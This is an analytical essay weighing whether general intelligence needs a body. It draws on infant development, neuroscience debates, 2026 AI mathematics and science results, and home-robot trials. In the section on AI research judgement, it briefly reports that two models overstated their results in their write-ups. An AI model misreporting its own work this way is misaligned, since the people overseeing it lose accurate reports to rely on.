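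Human babies go through a similar change. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, report that babies who have just started crawling will plunge off a bed or a staircase, but begin to avoid such drops within two to four weeks. Better depth perception can't explain the change, because babies can already judge depth months earlier. Painful falls don't explain it either, because they have little or no relation to later caution. Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation that crawling teaches babies to use what they see to keep their balance, so they begin to feel unsteady at the edge of a drop.

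Crawling also seems to help with finding things. In a standard test, an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then, while the baby watches, hides it in another. Young babies keep searching the first place. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe a study in which babies of eight and a half months did better if they could already crawl. Babies who had only moved about in a wheeled baby-walker did better too, which suggests that the experience of moving matters and not just the physical maturity that crawling requires.

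The benefits may not last, though. In work from Oudgenoeg-Paz's own group, the age at which children first moved by themselves did not predict their spatial memory at four and six, but how much they explored did. Another study found a link with visual and spatial memory that persisted into adulthood. Anderson and colleagues believe that locomotion causes some of these changes, but they also note that development can usually take more than one route, and that a few babies become wary of heights before they can crawl. Most babies learn these things by crawling, but for a theory of what intelligence requires, it matters more that children who never crawl can apparently learn many of them another way.

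### Motor cortex and the meaning of words

Brain scans provide another argument for the importance of movement. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller found that people who silently read "lick", "pick" and "kick" showed activity in or next to the brain areas that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Supporters of embodied cognition take such results to mean that understanding "kick" partly consists of re-enacting a kick. *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026) presents a current version of this view, in which the brain's systems for sensing and moving are crucially involved in language and conceptual thought.

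The cognitive neuroscientist Bradford Mahon thinks the motor activity in the scans is a side effect of understanding words. Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of grounded concepts, recounts Mahon's view in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*: the brain always works out a word's meaning first, in areas that don't deal with movement, and activity may then spread to the motor areas, depending on the context. Mahon argues that the mind must have "something like a clutch", so that thought can run without engaging the body. He and Alfonso Caramazza had earlier compared the motor activity to the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, which drooled when they heard a bell but didn't recognise it by drooling.

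In his 2014 book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*, Gregory Hickok makes a related case using evidence from brain damage and child development. Many people who lose the ability to produce speech after a stroke can still understand it, and babies understand words before they can say them. Neither should be possible if understanding speech required the brain systems that produce it. His opponents can answer that the damage was incomplete or that other parts of the brain took over.

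Both sides debated the question in a 2016 journal issue, and no contributor thought that sensing and movement could fully account for concepts. Brain scans taken while someone reads can't settle the remaining disagreement, because activity that produces understanding can look like activity that follows it. Even if Mahon and Hickok are wrong, the result would apply only to how human brains store the meaning of "kick", and a machine could store it differently.

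### What every one of these people has

The blind participants had four other senses, and Keller had three. The children with muscular atrophy could see, hear and reach. All of them felt hunger and pain, and had adults who responded to what they wanted. No human case lacks all of these at once. In place of such a case, there is only Chalmers's judgement that a person born without any senses would almost certainly never develop thought. If he is right, the reason probably has more to do with what a growing brain needs than with what thinking needs.

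People who grew up with limited senses or movement still inherited brains that evolved in animals that moved. Evolution may have built in much of what an untrained neural network would have to learn from data, and a human brain can compensate for a missing sense in ways that a model trained without images might not. In people born blind, for instance, the region that normally processes vision responds to language and may provide extra capacity for it, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021).

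The human cases are therefore strong evidence against narrow versions of the necessity claim, such as the claim that general intelligence requires sight or walking. They are almost no evidence against the broader claim that it requires a body, because all these people have bodies. The researcher in the earlier example should barely change her 40 per cent estimate.

The cases of people who grew up with limited senses or movement might change a forecaster's estimate of how long AGI would take if it needs a body. Someone who accepts these cases and still believes AGI needs a body has to say that general intelligence requires some sensing and acting, though perhaps no more than a weak arm, a sense of touch and someone to talk to. A simulated body might be enough to meet that requirement, which is much less demanding than building a humanoid robot that can cook. If this persuaded the forecaster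 to raise her chance of AGI by 2035, given that it needs a body, from 20 to 30 per cent, her overall forecast would rise from 50 to 54 per cent. She should not raise it much further, because a machine that lacks the inherited human brain might need far more experience than these people did.

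## Discoveries, research and planning by AI without a body

Everyone in the human cases had a body, so only machines can show what a mind can do without one. If general intelligence needs a body, disembodied systems should fail at some large class of mental work. New scientific problems and long plans are good tests for such a failure, because nobody can solve them by repeating what someone else has written. In 2026, AI systems produced a lot of evidence on both.

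### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and according to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly one half. The zeros determine how far the count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

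On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

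Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independent checkers then accepted the full proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check, which found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.

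It is harder to say how much of the discovery was Claude's. In August Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis. Anthropic says Claude found a new result about the function's zeros along the way, volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then checked it.

Alpöge had a larger part in the November proof. By his own account, he set out to combine two different ideas that had worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided the search to the right setting for the real one. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of certain points by building a function that vanishes many times at each of them, since a function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros. Vanishing many times means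 that the function's derivatives vanish there too, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, each imitating one repetition of the zero. Alpöge writes that this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

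Someone who thinks general intelligence needs a body can fairly object that a man with a body chose the direction of this proof, but other systems needed less human guidance.

### Hundreds of open problems

Earlier in November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem implies that, when answering a yes-or-no question about a set of data, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one on most random inputs. The system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis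 Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

A month before that, on 6 October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these were 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had posed to a model. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. The model used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper calls normal for research mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so it is unclear how much human hints contributed to the rest.

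Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the first days. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, "Quasi-Riemann", was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer's response is more useful for judging what the model did. A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

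Yudkowsky thinks it was reasonable to suspect, about earlier results, that AI was solving problems that happened to suit it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because, for decades beforehand, people had named it as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his argument in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A count of solved problems supports the same conclusion. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the gain was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under 12 months, but that shows little about their value. The paper suggested a crude measure, the rate at which mathematicians solve problems on existing lists. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) later took a similar approach, ranking open problems by how often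 papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December. The previous record for a single year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of the AI results were not lucky finds of a single exception to a rule.

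### The reply that mathematics needs a body least

Defenders of the necessity claim can say that mathematics is where a body matters least, because it is formal work on symbols. Similar views were published before the proofs, which makes this reply more credible than if it had first been made afterwards. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Tan and Jaiswal accepted in 2023 that software could reach human level at single intellectual abilities. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, also had his imaginary thinker without senses begin with arithmetic.

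George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build mathematical ideas out of physical experience, such as collecting objects or moving along a path. Their theory is about human mathematics, so a machine that does original mathematics without a body contradicts it only if the theory is taken to mean that all original mathematics requires a body.

The results are harder to reconcile with Zahavy's view that mathematics also needs leaps that language models can't make. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The solutions that impressed Sauer made such connections. It is less clear whether the Riemann proof contains a new type of mathematics, because the proof is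 long and rough, which makes it hard to study. If mathematicians decide that it does, and that Claude supplied it, Zahavy will have to explain how a system without the "embodied simulation" he describes made the leap, though he could still argue that physics is different.

A separate objection is that theorems are not the purpose of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis gives one of his best theorems as an example, since its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right.

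By this standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody has read are an incomplete achievement. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but the draft still leaves 13 steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language. But a version of the Lean proof more than 200 times shorter appeared within five days. Even if Bessis is right about what mathematics is for, how hard a proof is for people to follow has little to do with whether the prover had a body.

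In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. They include a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which he does not expect anyone to use soon. He does expect the ideas in the results to have practical value eventually. For now, a defender of the necessity claim can say that this work has dealt only with symbols.

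That limits how far the proofs should change anyone's view on whether general intelligence needs a body, however surprising they were. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These are seven mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Williams also reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, might come in 2050.

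The researcher in the earlier example, who gives the necessity claim a 40 per cent chance, might have thought the year's mathematics 5 per cent likely if the claim is true and 6 per cent likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is five sixths, so her belief in the claim falls only to 36 per cent. The proofs should have a much larger effect on her view of how fast software is improving. If she raised the chance of AGI by 2035, given that it needs no body, from 70 to 80 per cent, her overall forecast would rise from 50 to 59 per cent. Only two of those nine points would come from her change of mind about bodies.

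### Physics, proteins and forecasts

Physics might seem a better test because it is about the material world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had first marked several of its answers wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

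Each problem was well defined, however, and the relevant theory already existed. Working out what a theory implies is deduction, which Zahavy expected language models to master. None of the problems required a new principle, so a 98 per cent score is good evidence of how well AI can assist research, but weak evidence of whether it could find a new principle, as Einstein did with his lift thought experiment.

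Laboratory tests can show whether a protein designed by AI binds to its target. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

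The protein designs show that software can work out new facts about matter without touching it. But human designers have no bodily feel for molecules either, because handling objects in childhood is little help in judging how a chain of amino acids will fold. A supporter of embodiment could therefore reasonably have expected this success.

Forecasting is closer to the ordinary world, because predicting an election or a company's decision requires weighing incomplete news and guessing how people will behave. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

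The forecasting tie is more of a problem for the necessity claim than the proofs are, because people who think understanding comes from living in the world would hardly have named forecasting as a field that doesn't require it. The bots did have some advantages that everyday life doesn't offer, since people had already turned the uncertain future into precise questions with deadlines, and reporters had written down much of the evidence. The researcher might put the chance of such a tie by now at 50 per cent if general intelligence needs a body and 70 per cent if it does not. The tie alone would then lower her belief in the claim from 40 to 32 per cent. Adding the mathematics would lower it to 28 per cent, but she should stay slightly above that because both results come from the same rapid improvement in language models.

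### Plans that take days

A system can solve single problems well and still fail at a long project. In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could make progress on translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to formalise the theorem since 2024. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own and produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days.

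The work depended on dividing the proof into units that Anthropic calls "cards". Each card holds the statement of one theorem and, once the system accepts it, the proof. The cards are points in a shared graph that records which theorems depend on which others, so Claude can set a hard theorem aside while it states and proves the simpler ones beneath it. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, including roughly 2.5 million lines of software-generated boilerplate. That is an average of nearly two theorems a minute, day and night.

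Claude had to keep thousands of intermediate goals consistent with a distant one, which is planning by any ordinary standard. But it had help that many plans lack, because Wiles and later mathematicians had already shown that a route existed, and Lean rejected each faulty step at once. The Pokémon games that Claude models finished earlier in the year also had clear goals and quick feedback, but they are weaker examples of planning without a body because the model steers a character through a simulated world.

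Williams raises the possibility that skill at solving the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner must predict which relatives will quarrel, and finds out whether the prediction was right only when it is too late to change the plan.

A body might help with that, since planners draw on years of being guests themselves. But Yudkowsky suggests a different explanation. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On his view, AI should do worse at planning weddings because nobody can run ten thousand of them and score the results. If the lack of a body is the obstacle, AI should also struggle with physical tasks that are easy to score and do well at abstract ones that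 are hard to score. If Yudkowsky is right, it should do the opposite. Research is a good test of the two explanations because much of it is abstract and hard to score.

### Weak research judgement or a missing body

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human method they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

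These are the year's clearest failures in scientific work, and a missing body explains them poorly. AI research happens on computers. A researcher writes code, reads charts and decides what to try next, and an AI agent can do all of this too. The thinking reading therefore gives no particular reason to expect trouble here. The learning reading gives a faint one, since good judgement about experiments might grow out of years of dealing with a world that resists one's efforts. Nobody in the debate seems to have predicted that disembodied AI would fail at this in particular.

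Another result in Epoch AI's test counts against the view that the models lacked a leap that only an embodied mind can make. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but they still did not fully solve the task. At least part of the difficulty must therefore lie in carrying out an idea and testing it properly.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured judgement more directly in *TasteVal*. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a better score had to come from better choices. They also recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as those attempts.

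The efficiency of AI on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a gain of roughly eightfold in nine months. None of the models had a body during that period, so engineers could fix whatever held the earlier ones back without giving them one.

A defender of the necessity claim can answer that choosing experiments well is a narrower skill than inventing a method, and that a limit may appear only at the harder task. Jaffe and Sherburn's result does not rule this out. Repeating Epoch AI's test with newer models that have not seen the human method would help test this. Including a research problem of this kind in the matched experiment proposed earlier would be better still. If the model trained to act through a body invented better training methods than the others, that would surprise sceptics of the necessity claim.

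So far, the failures are only weak evidence about whether general intelligence needs a body. The researcher might think them 90 per cent likely if it does and 85 per cent likely if it doesn't, because AI's research judgement was immature in either case. The failures would then raise a 40 per cent belief that it needs a body to only 41 per cent. They are a better reason to doubt that AI will soon run its own research without help, which affects when AGI arrives whether or not it needs a body.

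### What the systems learned from and worked with

None of these systems is known to be text-only, so their successes do not refute LeCun's claim that text alone will never be enough. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models process images, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra learned from video demonstrations in the *ICLWorld* tests. The companies disclose little about how they train their unreleased models, but those models probably process images too.

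| Task | System | Learned from | Worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude model | Probably text and images | A mathematician and the Lean proof checker |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Unreleased Anthropic model in a startup's research system | Probably text and images | Lean, which certified the proof |
| OpenAI's 372 results | An OpenAI model | Probably text and images | Lean, for 42 per cent of the results |
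| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Claude | Text and images | Lean and a shared graph of theorems |
| Physics calculations | GPT-6 Astra | Text and images | Written problems, with no laboratory |
| Protein designs | GPT-6.2 | Text and images | Code, specialised biology models and laboratory tests |
| Forecasts | Ten bots | Varies by bot | Questions that people had written |
| Inventing a training method | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Text and images | Computers for running experiments |
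| Choosing experiments | Claude Opus 5.5 | Text and images | A separate coding agent |

Images produced only small gains in the matched experiments, so seeing pictures probably contributed little to the proofs. The proof checker probably contributed much more, because it gave Claude something outside its own text that could show it was wrong. Ma and Narayanan say this sort of responsive digital environment can replace a body. If a critic counted a proof checker or a laboratory as a kind of body, a mathematician's pencil might have to count too.

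Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough about these models to rule out that they were trained with robots or simulated bodies. If the companies confirmed that they had used neither, the same results would count against the claim that general intelligence needs a body to learn, as well as the claim that it needs one to think.

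## Robots tested in homes they had never seen

If general intelligence needs a body, AGI may not be possible until robots can handle the ordinary world, and homes are one of the hardest parts of it. Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where engineers decide in advance what the robot will encounter and where. Homes differ in their furniture, drawers, lighting and mess. A robot that has learned to make one bed can fail at the next if that bed is higher or closer to the wall.

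Robot makers have often avoided this problem by collecting training data in the rooms where they later tested the robot, or in very similar ones. Three trials between April 2025 and September 2026 removed that advantage. Their results are zero-shot, meaning that the particular task, place or robot being tested was not in the training data. The trials differed in which of these was new and in how they were scored, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

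### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *π0.5* (2025), by Black, Brown and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one such model. It starts out as a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

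Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the movements the robot made. Training looks for the model π that makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, by maximising the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here a is the next stretch of movement, o is the camera and joint readings, and ℓ is the instruction. The model learns by imitation rather than trial and error.

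When the robot is at work, π0.5 makes two predictions. Given "clean the bedroom" and the current images, it first writes itself a short step, such as "pick up the pillow". It then predicts the movements for that step. If s is the step, the calculation is

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

Once the model has produced the instruction "pick up the pillow", a smaller network called the action expert predicts the movement and no longer needs the overall goal of a clean bedroom as input. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them over ten rounds until they form 50 target positions, which make up one second of smooth movement. It learned to do this from recorded movements that engineers had blended with random noise.

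Very little of the training data came from the kind of robot and task that Black and colleagues tested. In the first phase, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and captioned pictures from the web.

### π0.5 and the number of training homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. Each task lasted about two to five minutes, and the results are averages over ten attempts. The robots received only the general command and worked out the steps themselves.

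The robots received partial credit. With four dishes to move, a robot earned one point for each dish it picked up and another for each one that reached the sink. On this measure, the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

The researchers also studied how many homes a robot must learn from before it can cope with a new one. They trained versions of the model on chores recorded in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples so that only the variety of locations changed. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms, and added bed-making to the list of chores.

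Scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model that had practised in the test rooms, but it was also trained on data from other robots and the web. A version trained only on the chores recorded in the 104 locations did much worse.

A robot can match a model trained on the same rooms and still be bad at housework, because both can fail for the same reasons. π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm blocked its view of spills, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

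Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), shows what each source of data contributed. In one test, the robot had to find a named object among others and put it in a drawer or sink. The researchers repeated the test, using only the drawer, with kinds of object missing from the robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles.

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
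|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without pictures and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns can't be compared with each other because the tests differed. Web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones. A robot can apparently learn what a funnel is from captioned pictures, without ever picking one up. In both tests, recordings from other robots helped more than web data did.

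### π0.7 on an unfamiliar arm

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a later model from April 2026, also learned from clumsy recordings. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*) labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from one to five, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from a poor performance without copying it, because at run time the operators always ask for top quality and no mistakes. They can also give it a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates this picture, building on BAGEL, the image generator from the experiments on removing the visual part of a model.

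In one test, the model had to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a much smaller and lighter robot, and none on the UR5e, so the model had to adapt the skill to arms with a different reach, weight and shape. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts.

Ten of the company's best remote operators then tried the same task. They had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e before. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, they scored 90.9 per cent and the model scored 85.6.

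People controlling the small robot usually tilt its gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the model instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. Some of what it had learned about folding therefore did not depend on the body used to make the recordings. Still, the experts in this comparison were controlling unfamiliar robots remotely, and a person using their own hands would rarely fail to fold a shirt.

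π0.7 could also do some short tasks that its makers had never recorded, such as wiping headphones with a cloth or pressing the plunger of a coffee maker. Longer new tasks defeated it. Asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. But the robot could do it when a person coached it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

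The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a planner that produces the instructions itself. With this planner, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach, and nobody had to record any new movements. The model could already make the necessary movements but could not put them in the right order. Its robot data contained no air-fryer episodes, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' datasets.

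Black and colleagues tested a disembodied system as a source of such plans by having GPT-4 choose each of π0.5's steps from a list of common ones. GPT-4 gave the worst results of the methods they compared, while π0.5's own choices beat even those of a human expert. This could suggest that planning physical work requires experience with robots, but GPT-4 was already an old model, and it had only a description of the task and the list of steps. Repeating the test with a current model would be much more informative.

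Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. When the researchers reversed these instructions, the earlier models mostly failed to follow the change. π0.7 did much better, although it needed the generated pictures to return the food to the fridge. Spiegel suspects that such models rely on shortcuts, which would predict failure in these cases. The improvement is evidence against shortcuts being a fixed limit, but two reversed chores are a small sample.

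### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

In the largest of the three trials, a model called Helix 2.5 controlled a humanoid robot. The robot had to tidy toys in a living room, fold towels and make a bed. In September 2026 the company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trial, and its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video of the robot working in them.

Figure collected no data in these homes. Park (2026) describes the test setup in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* ("Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had never seen"). The company bought the test toys, towels and bedding separately, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them had appeared in the training data for the chores. The robot used each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding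 instead of laying them out in fixed positions.

The scoring was much stricter than π0.5's because an attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole chore. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. There were also time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

The comparison was also unusually well controlled, because Figure trained two versions of the system with the same design and the same data on the three chores, then gave them the same tests. One version started with random settings, and the other had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities.

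| Chore | What the robot had to do | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Put two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, and smooth the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
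| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the version without video, but the counts give 8.3 per cent. Either way, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Only the homes and objects were new to the robot. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes to test its robot's housework door to door") reports that Helix 2.5 had learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere. Figure also used a separate version of the model for each chore, whereas π0.7 is a single model that handles many tasks.

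Whether a 56 per cent success rate is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted all three chores done would get them about one time in six, if success at each chore were independent of the others. But the robot's success rate on individual objects is fairly high, which is hard to see from the strict scoring. A robot that clears away all 14 toys in 40 per cent of its attempts must be dealing with about 94 per cent of the toys, if its mistakes are independent. The equivalent figure for towels is 89 per cent. A few more points of reliability on each object would therefore mean many more finished chores. At 99 per cent per toy, the robot would clear the whole room 87 per cent of the time.

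The robot could also recover from some mistakes. When it failed to grasp the last toy in one demonstration, it tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) ("Figure's new model does housework in 30 unfamiliar homes"). The same report found the robot precise but slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) ("Robot enters 30 unfamiliar homes with no preparation and gets to work") called it disappointing that the trial had only three chores. It added that rented homes may lack the worst everyday clutter, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable between the sofa cushions. It suggested that a limited trial with real households would be more attractive once the robot could do 10 to 12 kinds of chore with 80 to 90 per cent success.

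Figure expects more video to bring such numbers closer. It trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. The largest model's error could be predicted almost exactly from the smaller runs. But the experiment didn't measure how many chores the robot finished, which may not rise steadily as prediction error falls.

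The supply of video is growing quickly. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported that people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reported that by October the rate was 35 minutes, from more than 90,000 contributors a week. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power, which will start to become available in the second half of 2027, so any large jump from more computing is more likely in 2028 than in 2027.

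### Checking the results against Brooks's forecasts

As of mid-2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that today's humanoids will learn skilled handwork, expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home no earlier than 2026, and a product that can do so no earlier than 2030. He also expected robots' dexterity to remain poor beyond 2036.

Helix 2.5 is the closest any of these trials comes to the demonstration he described, but it doesn't meet all his conditions.

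| Condition | What happened in the Helix 2.5 trial |
|---|---|
| Almost any US home | 30 unfamiliar homes, all in one region |
| Clutter | Staff scattered 13 to 15 toys, but the homes may have lacked ordinary mess |
| Steps | None of the three chores required climbing any |
| People present | Staff were there and one handed the robot a basket, but the homes were rented for the trial |

Steps are the clearest gap, because many American homes have stairs and a robot that can't climb them can't reach the whole house. People matter for safety as well as movement, because a toddler doesn't know to keep out of the way of a 61-kilogram machine as staff do.

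In another respect, the 56 per cent understates how close the robot came to meeting Brooks's condition. He asked for a robot that can get around, but if a robot crosses a bedroom perfectly and leaves a duvet corner hanging, Figure's trial counts that as a failure. A test of his forecast would score movement separately from chores and include stairs, pets and people who aren't employees.

Even a complete demonstration this year would fit Brooks's forecast, because 2026 is the earliest date he thought possible. He has a separate category for forecasts that come true in an unexpected way, which might suit a robot that meets his wording but not his intent.

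The forecast about products is easier to get wrong, because companies are already taking orders. 1X opened orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, at $20,000. But 爱范儿 reports that human operators wearing virtual-reality headsets must take over for almost anything complicated, such as loading a dishwasher or folding a sweater. A robot on sale in 2028 that found its way around most homes unaided would be evidence that the technology had arrived early, but one that needs a remote human for chores like these is not.

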